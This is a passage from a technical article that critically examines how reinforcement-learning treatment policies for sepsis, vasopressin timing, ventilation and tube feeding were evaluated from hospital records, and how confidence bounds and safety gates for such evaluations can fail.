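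An analyst can reweight the data to correct for a different mix of patients if both hospitals record severity in the same way, but not for patients who respond differently to the same treatment. The same recommendation may also mean a different dose at another hospital. Gottesman and colleagues defined dose levels by quartiles of the doses in their data, so recalculating the quartiles at a hospital where doctors prescribe lower doses would make the same recommendation mean a smaller dose. Sun and Tang avoided this by using fixed limits, with the top vasopressor level starting at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

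The clearer evidence on transfer between hospitals comes from models that predict sepsis rather than choose treatments. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals were already using. The model identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, a 2026 multicentre study, found that differences between hospitals can affect a model's performance. It recommends that hospitals validate a model locally before using it, and suggests that they could adapt one with a modest sample of their own patients, such as 1,000 cases.

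Local validation is much harder for a treatment policy than for a prediction model. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis. When its clinicians don't follow a policy's recommendation, the hospital cannot observe what the outcome would have been, so it needs another off-policy evaluation, with a new estimate of local practice and a new test of overlap. If it bins the new records the same way, the second evaluation may detect a difference between hospitals but will repeat the first one's timing errors.

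Practice also changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, cautions that off-policy evaluations may not hold as treatment patterns change. A new guideline changes the behaviour policy, which an analyst can re-estimate from recent records. If other parts of care improve too, the same dose of fluid may lead to a different outcome than it did ten years earlier, in which case the old returns no longer apply. Rhee's main stroke analysis used only patients admitted after a guideline change. This restriction makes the records more relevant to current care but leaves fewer patients whose treatment matches the new policy.

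## What did the best-known clinical claims rest on?

Each published claim rests on one combination of patients, time steps, reward and estimator, and another combination might have given a different answer. The best-known claim concerns the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose developers later called it nowhere near ready for use. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

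### How the AI Clinician got its score

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, all at one Boston hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals in a separate database, eRI. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the steps into 750 patient conditions. The treatments were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They counted how often each treatment led from one condition to another, dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100.

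They did this 500 times, each time with a different random 80% of the Boston records, and evaluated each policy on the other 20% by weighted importance sampling (WIS). To measure uncertainty they used the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same patients, with repeats, and recalculates the estimate for each sample. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound and tested it on eRI, where its median estimate was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for clinicians.

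Testing at other hospitals is a stricter check than using a second sample from Boston, and dropping rare transitions limits extrapolation. But the estimate still depends on how many patients' treatment matched the policy. The researchers softened the policy so that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. If that 1% is shared equally, a single treatment that differs from the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a matching one would, so that patient contributes very little to the estimate.

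Clinicians gave close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time. If both doses matched that often, independently at each of 14 steps, fewer than one of the 79,073 patients would match at every step. But matches are not independent, because a patient who needs little treatment can match at many steps in a row, which again favours mild cases.

The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. In eRI, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. With a discount factor of 0.99 and stays of 14 steps, that mortality gives a value of about 58, close to the 56.9 reported for clinicians. On the same scale, the estimate of 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 1.4%. Even with no discounting, it would mean about 8%. Komorowski and colleagues never claimed such a reduction, and wrote that cutting sepsis mortality by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year. *Ignore, Trust,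 or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, is less careful and credits models such as the AI Clinician with the potential to reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

The comparison was also sensitive to how the researchers modelled clinicians' behaviour. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these estimates. In the rest, the two were not clearly separated.

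Their other main evidence was a plot of mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy advised. Mortality was lowest where the difference was smallest, for both fluids and vasopressors. According to the news report *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time, but the records cannot show this for individual decisions.

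### The critics and the replies

Gottesman and colleagues had described several of these weaknesses before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Three of the group also co-wrote that paper. Gottesman and colleagues used the same database, the same 25 treatments and, for their value estimates, the same number of patient conditions. Their warnings about the small number of matching patients, and about mortality plots that make even random treatment look good, therefore applied closely to the AI Clinician.

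They also tested how much the recommendations depend on the clustering. They sorted patients into 100 conditions, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 conditions instead of 100, the match with the first policy fell to about 14%. A bootstrap on the chosen policy does not measure this instability, because it resamples the patients but keeps the policy fixed.

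Jeter, Josef and colleagues directly challenged the work of Komorowski and colleagues in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and Komorowski and colleagues replied point by point. One objection was that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the critics' runs. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy counts only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way. They argued that a strong bias towards healthy patients would make the AI policy mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

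That argument is about what the policy recommends, but the objection is about which patients the estimate counts. A policy can recommend vasopressors for many patients even though its score comes from the few whose actual care matched its recommendations, and those few may be unusually well. Reporting how many patients were heavily weighted and how ill they were would answer the objection better.

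To show that the policy avoids rare treatments, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 conditions, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. If a patient passes through three conditions in a row where the rate is 5%, about one record in 8,000 will match the policy at all three.

The critics also asked how well the patient model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. The figures are close, but this simulation tested the model on the treatments for which it had the most data, so it gives little information about the model's accuracy under the AI policy.

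Komorowski and colleagues conceded a flaw in the mortality plot. It averages the difference between the given and recommended doses over the stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as having followed the policy exactly. They drew a new version that adds up the absolute differences, so they no longer cancel. But patients who stay longer or need more drugs can accumulate a larger total, and they are also more likely to die.

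Some of Komorowski and colleagues' replies are convincing. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the work with their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so their failure is weak evidence about the original policy. They also preferred a reward tied to blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving such short-term measures has sometimes worsened survival in trials, which is a good reason to reward survival at 90 days.

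The critics also showed the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed at 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while clinicians barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues called the example cherry-picked and suggested that outside factors probably explained it. A likely factor in such cases is a decision to stop trying to prolong life. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), clinicians often withdraw vasopressors because the patient is moving to comfort care, and the records don't label whether that or recovery was the reason.

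The AI Clinician study tried to exclude such patients. It removed those who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of data collection, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule misses patients whose clinicians decided not to raise the dose, and those who died two days later.

When asked about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, Komorowski and colleagues pointed to the uncertainty about when to start the drugs. They added that the system "could have learnt some incorrect decisions in this first model" and therefore needed prospective testing.

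Later work on sepsis records has not strengthened the original result. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) used MIMIC-III and 25 treatments, and found that departing from physicians' choices sharply lowered the estimated value. The paper's method, which departs from those choices only when a statistical test supports doing so, hardly departed at all. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Park, Sivaraman and Perer found that adding clinicians' treatments to a model of how sepsis severity would change did not significantly improve its predictions. This preliminary result does not prove that the treatments have no effect, but if their effects are so hard to detect, a large estimated difference between two dosing policies needs another explanation.

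### OVISS and earlier vasopressin

A more recent claim, published in a leading medical journal, concerns septic shock. Norepinephrine is the first-choice vasopressor for this condition. Clinicians may add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials have not settled when to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for starting vasopressin.

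The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. In the external data, it recommended the drug for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (median 0.20 versus 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and had less organ failure.

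The first piece of evidence was a WIS estimate that the rule's average return was 31 points higher than the clinicians' in the external data (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. An interval about that wide is expected with so few patients. Because it includes both 0 and 31, the internal test neither supports nor contradicts the external result.

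These points are not deaths prevented. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on an intensive-care website, sets out how patients earned them:

- Death costs 20 points.
- Each hour survived earns 1 point.
- A fall in organ-failure score earns 3 points.
- A fall in lactate, a fall in norepinephrine dose, or a return to adequate blood pressure each earns 1 point.

The review notes that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours has the same score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. Preventing all of those deaths would add only about 8 points by removing the penalty for death. If the difference of 31 is on this scale, most of it must come from hours survived and measurements such as lactate.

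The article's main text reports no effective sample size (ESS), but its other counts indicate how much the rule overlapped with actual treatment. The rule advised vasopressin for 8,884 patients, of whom 338 (about 4%) received it in the hour advised. Treatment also matched the rule for patients who were never advised vasopressin and never received it, a group of about 509 if all the published counts describe the external cohorts. On that assumption, only these 847 patients, or 8% of the cohort, have a non-zero weight under a fixed rule. The ESS would be lower than 847 because their weights differ.

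### Agreement with the rule and survival

The finding that reached most readers came from a different analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the clinician's decision agreed with the rule in each hour, then related agreement to death in hospital. They weighted the patients to adjust for recorded differences that affected treatment. The adjusted odds of death were lower when care followed the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

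The authors have a reasonable case. The association appeared in databases from different hospital systems. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher mortality, so the method does not make every rule look beneficial. The mechanism is also plausible, because patients in septic shock often lack natural vasopressin and the drug reduces the norepinephrine they need. In an earlier randomised trial, patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more from vasopressin, although the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10).

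The comparison with simple rules has another possible explanation. A rule that starts vasopressin only when lactate is high starts it in very sick patients, so following the rule may look harmful because of how sick they already are. The learned rule starts vasopressin in patients who are less ill, which could make following it look beneficial. Moreover, if a patient recovers before the point at which the rule would start vasopressin, their treatment matches the rule in every hour. The weighting corrects for these differences only as far as the records capture them.

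The table shows how the association changed under other analyses.

| Analysis | Adjusted odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, adjusted for features of the hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant | |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not statistically significant | |

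The Pittsburgh hospitals supplied 61% of the external patients. A loss of significance does not prove that the effect is absent, but a two-hour step and an equal weighting are both reasonable choices. The Bottom Line describes the original reward values as arbitrary.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for hidden causes. Their E-value was the 1.46 mentioned earlier, low enough for a moderately strong hidden cause to explain the association. It matches the usual approximation for common outcomes, which uses the square root of the odds ratio. The same calculation for the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives about 1.27, so an even weaker hidden cause could make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon clinicians controlled it. The Bottom Line lists two more missing factors, heart ultrasound findings and the patient's response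 to fluid, both of which doctors may use when deciding on vasopressin.

The researchers ran two more tests for associations that should not exist. In the first, the outcome was whether death fell in an odd or an even time block. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), which they interpreted as no association. But a hidden difference in severity would raise deaths in odd and even blocks alike, so this test could not reveal it. The second test replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule had an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This test is more useful because it shows that agreement with an arbitrary rule was not enough to produce an apparent benefit.

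Agreement with the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), a secondary result that readers should treat with caution. According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in mortality and little improvement in kidney function. Those trials did not test this rule, and better timing might matter, but confounding could also produce an association this large.

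The Bottom Line also lists problems with the method. The learning algorithm was not penalised for choosing treatments that clinicians never gave to patients in a particular condition. The researchers capped the largest weights in the agreement analysis, and the review lists as open questions how many they capped and how accurately they modelled clinicians' choices. It still concludes that "this trial would support a survival benefit" from earlier vasopressin, but OVISS was not a trial and assigned no patient to any treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues are more careful, accepting that confounding may have obscured the true effects and saying that use at the bedside requires randomised trials.

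### VentPilot and the problem of easy patients

VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends settings for mechanical ventilators. Researchers in Seoul and at several American centres trained it on patient records and intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) examines the evidence. Its author, Azra Bihorac, leads a group that works on similar methods.

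The study used 3,002 patients to develop VentPilot, 283 to test it at the same Seoul hospital and 1,011 to test it at the Mayo Clinic. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Ventilator-free days usually count the days a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator during the first 28, with death scored as zero. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but its result is in units of the study's reward, and it did not produce the figures in days.

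Nonalgorithmic suggests that agreement with an algorithm may be more common when a patient is easier to manage. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are stable and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are unstable and average 10, and following the algorithm's advice has no effect on these outcomes. If clinicians follow it closely for 70% of the stable patients and 30% of the unstable ones, the patients with high agreement average 17 days and the others 13, a four-day difference that the algorithm did not cause.

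Weighting would remove this difference if the records fully captured stability. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical studies of safety, usability and impact.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DeepEN, a policy for tube feeding in intensive care, on the records of 11,378 patients in MIMIC-IV, using conservative Q-learning. Every four hours, it recommends one of four levels each of calories, protein and water. The researchers measured how far each patient's feeding was from the policy's advice, on average. After they adjusted for age, sex, weight and a score of organ failure, each additional level of distance was associated with 2.9 times the odds of death.

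They did the same for random feeding and found no association, which they took as a sign that DeepEN had learned something relevant to outcomes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because distance from DeepEN's advice may partly measure how ill the patient is. That advice depends on 102 variables, most of which the regression did not adjust for. Random advice does not depend on the patient's condition, so distance from it reveals little about severity.

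Another of their results supports this suspicion. For a policy trained simply to imitate clinicians, patients whose feeding was further from the policy's advice had lower odds of death. If this link were causal, unusual feeding would save lives, yet the imitation policy's predicted mortality was 22.6%, practically the same as the 22.8% for clinicians. Agreement with a policy's advice probably reflects something about the patients as well as the quality of their feeding.

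### Turning a return into a mortality rate

The main claim for DeepEN is that mortality would fall from 22.8% to 18.8%, about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Tan and colleagues calculated these percentages from estimates of the average return. They used a doubly robust estimator, with predictions from FQE, to estimate returns of 9.48 for DeepEN and 8.11 for clinicians, then converted those returns into mortality.

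For the conversion, they trained a model to predict returns under the clinicians' own choices and grouped patients by predicted return. In each group they counted the deaths. This gives a curve $g$ that falls as the return rises, and they read the new policy's mortality off it:

$$\hat m(\pi_e)=g\big(\hat V^{\pi_e}\big),\qquad g(v)=\Pr(\text{death}\mid \text{predicted return}=v,\ \text{care under }\pi_b)$$

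The method assumes that a given return means the same risk of death under the new policy as it did among patients whom clinicians treated. This is true by arithmetic if the return scores only survival, without discounting: on a scale from −100 to 100, a return of 58 always means that 21% die. DeepEN's return also rewards keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium close to target, so the same return can come from different combinations of survival and laboratory results.

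The curve slopes downwards because, among patients whom clinicians treated, the healthier ones tend to have better laboratory results and to survive more often. If a new feeding policy corrected everyone's glucose and sodium but saved nobody, the average return could still rise from 8.11 to 9.48, and the curve would give a mortality of 18.8% although 22.8% of patients still died. Survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15, but the researchers scaled the laboratory rewards so that they typically totalled about 3 points per patient, which is enough to account for the whole gain of 1.37.

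Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with different weights for the laboratory results.

| Weight of laboratory results relative to survival | Predicted mortality under DeepEN |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% |
| 0.1 | 19.2% |
| 0.2 (chosen) | 18.8% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 22.0% |

When the reward counted only survival, the predicted mortality was 22.1%, with a margin of 1.3 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the clinicians' 22.8%. Nearly all of the advantage appeared after the researchers added laboratory results to the reward. Tan and colleagues argue that such frequent signals help the algorithm learn because survival is known only at the end. They may be right, but a similar pattern would appear if the conversion counted better laboratory results as better survival. Evaluating all six policies on survival alone would make the two explanations easier to separate.

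They checked the curve against the clinicians' own patients. It estimated mortality at 22.8%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This agreement confirms that the curve describes the patients it came from, but it cannot show that the same relationship would hold under different feeding.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* also converted returns into mortality, for seven policies with different rewards. Predicted mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. The margin given for each figure was at most 0.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the range across the different rewards.

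## Can a confidence bound turn the estimate into a safety guarantee?

The claims for the AI Clinician and DeepEN rest mainly on estimates of how well the policies would do on average. Before using a policy on patients, a hospital would also want to know how badly it could plausibly do. Analysts can address this with a 95% *lower confidence bound*, which is designed to exceed the policy's true value in at most 5% of possible data sets. If even this bound is above the value of current practice, there seems to be a good case for using the policy.

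### A procedure that can refuse

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to calculate such bounds from importance-weighted returns. The same three researchers then built a release procedure around them in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). This approach, usually called *safe policy improvement*, has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the value of current practice, and a tolerated error rate $\delta$, such as 5%.
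2. Set aside four-fifths of the trajectories as a test set, and search for a new policy using only the rest.
3. Pick a single candidate, the one with the highest predicted value among the policies that seem likely to pass the test.
4. Calculate the candidate's lower bound on the test set, once.
5. Release the candidate if its bound is at least as high as the baseline. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

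If the assumptions hold, the procedure releases a policy worse than the baseline with probability at most $\delta$. This is true however the candidate was found, so a learning algorithm that is bad or overestimates the value of rare treatments leads to more refusals but not more bad releases. The strictest version of the bound needs no model of the disease. In tests on a grid, a hill-climbing car and an advertising simulator, the procedure wrongly approved policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the researchers had allowed 5%.

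Thomas and colleagues define *safe* entirely in terms of average return. They point out that calling a policy safe describes what the data justify believing about it, not a property of the policy itself.

### How wide is the margin?

The simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the number of patients and the range of the quantity being averaged. Put the returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $b$ be the largest value that a weighted return $W_iG_i$ could take. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

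$$V^{\pi_e}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,G_i\;-\;b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.012, so the margin is $0.012\,b$. The table shows the margin for different values of $b$, which on this scale is the largest possible weight.

| Largest weighted return, $b$ | Margin with 10,000 patients | Patients needed for a margin of 0.05 |
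|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 600 million |

A margin of 0.012 could confirm a two-percentage-point improvement in survival. But weights large enough to produce a margin of 12, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1, are common in this field, even when analysts cap the ratio at each step.

Thomas and colleagues ran into this problem in the hill-climbing task, using 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on that maximum, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a value that cannot be below 0.

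Their solution was to cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$. Capping usually introduces a bias of unknown size, but here the direction is known. No weighted return is negative, so capping can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With $Y_i=\min(W_iG_i,\,c)$ and $S^2$ for the sample variance of the $Y_i$, the bound is

$$V^{\pi_e}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\;-\;\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

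The analyst has to choose the threshold using data that don't go into the bound, so a twentieth of the trajectories was set aside for this. A low threshold cuts too much from the average, and a high one widens the margin. The best value in the hill-climbing task was around 100, which raised the lower bound to 0.154.

Even this bound needs a great deal of data to confirm a small gain. In a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, a new advertising policy earned 0.086 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 under the old one. With data from 2 million visitors, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. Thomas and colleagues thought such a small guaranteed gain might not justify switching, and collected data from 3 million more visitors, which raised the bound to 0.0803. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million was perhaps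 a week's traffic. By comparison, the MIMIC-III data that Gottesman and colleagues used covered 19,275 patients with sepsis. The number needed depends on the weights and the size of the gain, so a hospital might need fewer patients than the website needed visitors, but it can't collect records from another 3 million patients if the result is unclear.

Another option is to look only for policies that can be evaluated from the data. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez select reward functions whose policies stay fairly close to past performance and can be evaluated with high confidence. They apply this to critical care, where a single reward has to combine several clinical objectives.

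### What the error rate leaves out

The 5% chance of error in a 95% confidence bound covers only the chance variation in which patients were in the data. The bound also depends on assumptions. Thomas and colleagues assume that the exact probabilities behind each recorded decision, known as the behaviour policy, are available. A company that programs its own website has these probabilities, but a hospital has to estimate them, and the bound does not account for errors in those estimates. Thomas and colleagues also assume that the process stays the same over time, and warn that the guarantee is only approximate if it changes.

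A hidden cause that affects both treatment and survival can push the lower bound above the true value. Suppose the drug in the earlier example has no effect, but clinicians prefer to give it to healthier patients. Survival is then 74% among patients who got the drug, though it would be 70% if everyone got it and is 70% under current practice. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so with 10,000 patients the Hoeffding margin is 0.024 and the lower bound is about 71.6%. "Always give the drug" would therefore be released as a proven improvement. The intervals described earlier, which allow for hidden causes or unsupported treatments, address this kind of error, but they are wider and need their own assumptions.

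Thomas and colleagues prove that when overlap is missing, meaning the records lack some of the policy's treatments, the estimate is too low on average and the exact lower bound remains valid. The estimate is low because ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients, so anyone with a weight of zero counts as a return of zero.

The earlier policy of withholding treatment from critical patients had a true survival rate of 78%, compared with 86% under usual care. In a typical sample of 1,000 with no untreated critical patient, 760 patients survive with a weight of 1, so ordinary importance sampling estimates survival at 76%. With a cap fixed in advance at 1, the lower bound is 71%, and the procedure correctly rejects the policy.

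Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gave 95% survival on the same data. If an analyst bootstrapped that estimate, every resample would also lack untreated critical patients, and the 95% lower bound would be about 94%, far above both the true value and usual care. In data sets of this kind, 82% contain no untreated critical patient, so a bound with a nominal error rate of 5% would be wrong at least 82% of the time.

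Clinical studies generally use the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues call methods based on the bootstrap or the t-test only *semi-safe*, because they rest on an assumption that is reasonable but false. In their test on simulated data with a long upper tail, the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% even with small samples, while the exact bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap therefore works well when the sample includes the kinds of patients that matter, but it cannot account for kinds that are missing from the sample.

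### A sepsis policy that passed one test and failed another

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, applied this kind of test to MIMIC-III sepsis records. They trained a policy by batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) on 70% of the data. During training, they repeatedly used the other 30% to calculate a bootstrap lower bound on the policy's return, intending to call the policy ready once the bound exceeded the clinicians' average return.

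Whether the policy passed depended on the estimator. With WIS, the average estimate was slightly above the clinicians' value but the lower bound was not, so the policy failed. It also failed with a learned patient model, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of predicting a patient's next condition and when the stay would end. With the weighted doubly robust estimator, the lower bound was above the clinicians' value, so the policy passed.

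The policy's true value is unknown, so nobody can say which conclusion was right. In the researchers' simulated tasks, the doubly robust bound worked better because WIS failed to detect policies that were real improvements. But those tasks were easy to model. On sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues had found that an optimistic patient model biased the doubly robust estimate, and bootstrapping over patients does not remove that bias. A hospital that wanted to release the policy could choose the estimator whose bound supported release.

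### Scoring many policies and reporting the best

The procedure allows one candidate and one test because each additional test can raise the chance that a bad policy passes. If an analyst tests two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate biases that estimate upward, and the bias is large when there are many candidates. Suppose 50 policies all have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high. Its 95% lower bound is 1.64 standard errors lower, so on average the bound is still about 0.6 standard errors above the true value. In 92% of such analyses, at least one of the 50 lower bounds exceeds the true value. Policies learned from the same records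 have correlated errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

The risk of approving a bad policy accumulates over repeated tests, even if each test uses new data. Thomas and colleagues also proposed a version of their procedure that runs repeatedly, and originally stated that the chance of ever approving a bad policy was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after 20, so it no longer guarantees anything.

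An analyst who knows how many policies were tested can correct for the number of tests by making each one stricter. Testing each of 50 policies at an error rate of 0.1% keeps the overall rate at or below 5% and widens the Hoeffding margin by only about half, from $0.012\,b$ to $0.019\,b$. Alternatively, the analyst can choose a policy on one set of patients and report its bound on another. Komorowski and colleagues kept the policy with the highest lower bound out of 500, so the selection could have inflated that bound. It could not have inflated the result they reported from eRI, which came from other hospitals.

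Often, though, nobody has counted the tests. Trying another reward, step length or cap on the weights is also a test if the analyst sees the result before deciding what to report. Abdelwahed and colleagues used new test data for each evaluation in their simulations, but acknowledge that they reused the same sepsis patients throughout because they had too few to do otherwise. The problem also extends across studies, because many groups have published sepsis policies from the same database, MIMIC-III. A researcher who builds on the designs that worked is choosing them partly based on results from patients who will reappear in the new test set.

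The practical harm from reusing test data is less clear. Thomas and colleagues recommended a variant of their repeated procedure that reuses test data, because a larger test set helped more than the reuse hurt. Their low error rates come from that variant. Their exact bound was so conservative that reuse could add some error without pushing the error rate above the stated limit. A bootstrap bound leaves a smaller margin for this.

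### Gates that check the data

Recent proposals add a check on the records themselves. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends off-policy evaluation as a "natural deployment gate", with release only if a narrow interval lies above the value of current practice. Before that comes a *coverage gate*, which examines every time step and tells the analyst to stop unless three conditions hold:

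- The effective sample size (ESS) is at least 200.
- The 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the *leverage scores* is at most 0.5. A high leverage score means that a regression depends heavily on one unusual data point.

An analyst who fails the gate should report an interval for the policy's value and seek more data instead of trying to improve treatment. This rule would have prevented some of the weaker claims in this field. Pei and colleagues' sepsis policy had an effective sample size of 1.9, though they calculated it using weights for whole stays, which is a stricter standard than using weights for single steps.

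Passing the gate is weaker evidence than failing it. The survey describes the thresholds as practical defaults and lists a gate with proven error rates as an open problem. The analyst also clips the weights before checking them, so the condition on the 99th percentile cannot fail if the clipping limit is 30 or lower. The earlier policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would meet the conditions on ESS and weights.

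### Estimating the spread of outcomes

Even if the data pass every check and the bound is valid, it applies only to an average. Suppose patients spend an average of 18 hours a day within the target glucose range under each of two insulin policies. Every patient has 18 hours under the first policy, while under the second, 90% have 20 hours and 10% have none. The average return is the same for both, so a bound on it can't be used to tell them apart.

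*Distributional* off-policy evaluation estimates how returns would vary between patients under the new policy. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, do this by weighting each patient as in ordinary importance sampling, then counting the share of returns at or below each level $\nu$:

$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i\le\nu\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The analyst can use this curve to find the median, the variance or the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return among the worst-off share of patients. In the insulin example, the CVaR for the worst-off 10% is 18 hours under one policy and 0 under the other.

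They also put a confidence band around the whole curve. They calculate an interval at each of several levels, dividing the permitted error among them, and fill in the rest using the fact that the curve never falls. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the band contains the entire true curve, so bounds on the average, the median and CVaR all hold at once. An analyst can therefore check any number of these measures without increasing the error rate for that policy.

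Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the method has the usual weaknesses of importance sampling. They show that it works even when the records omit part of the patient's true condition, but this result relies on the recorded probabilities fully describing how the treatment was chosen. They do not fully describe it when clinicians act on unrecorded signs.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, avoid the weights with a method that resembles FQE. Each round of regression predicts every quantile of the return, not just its average. The algorithm forms the target for each step by adding the recorded reward to a random draw from the previous round's predicted distribution. They prove that, under their assumptions, estimating the whole distribution requires no more data than standard methods need for the average. Their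 estimates of the average also improved in their experiments. The assumptions include adequate coverage and a neural network that can closely approximate the result of every update. A rare disaster after a treatment that clinicians seldom gave would be missing from the predicted distribution, just as it is from the average.

In many sepsis studies, the spread of returns adds no information beyond the mortality rate. If the return records only survival or death, without discounting, that rate determines the whole distribution. CVaR for the worst-off 10% of patients is the same whether mortality is 21% or 18%, because all of them die in both cases. Distributional methods help when the return contains more detail, such as days without a ventilator or time with dangerously low glucose, and only for harms that the reward measures.

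### How many patients would be worse off?

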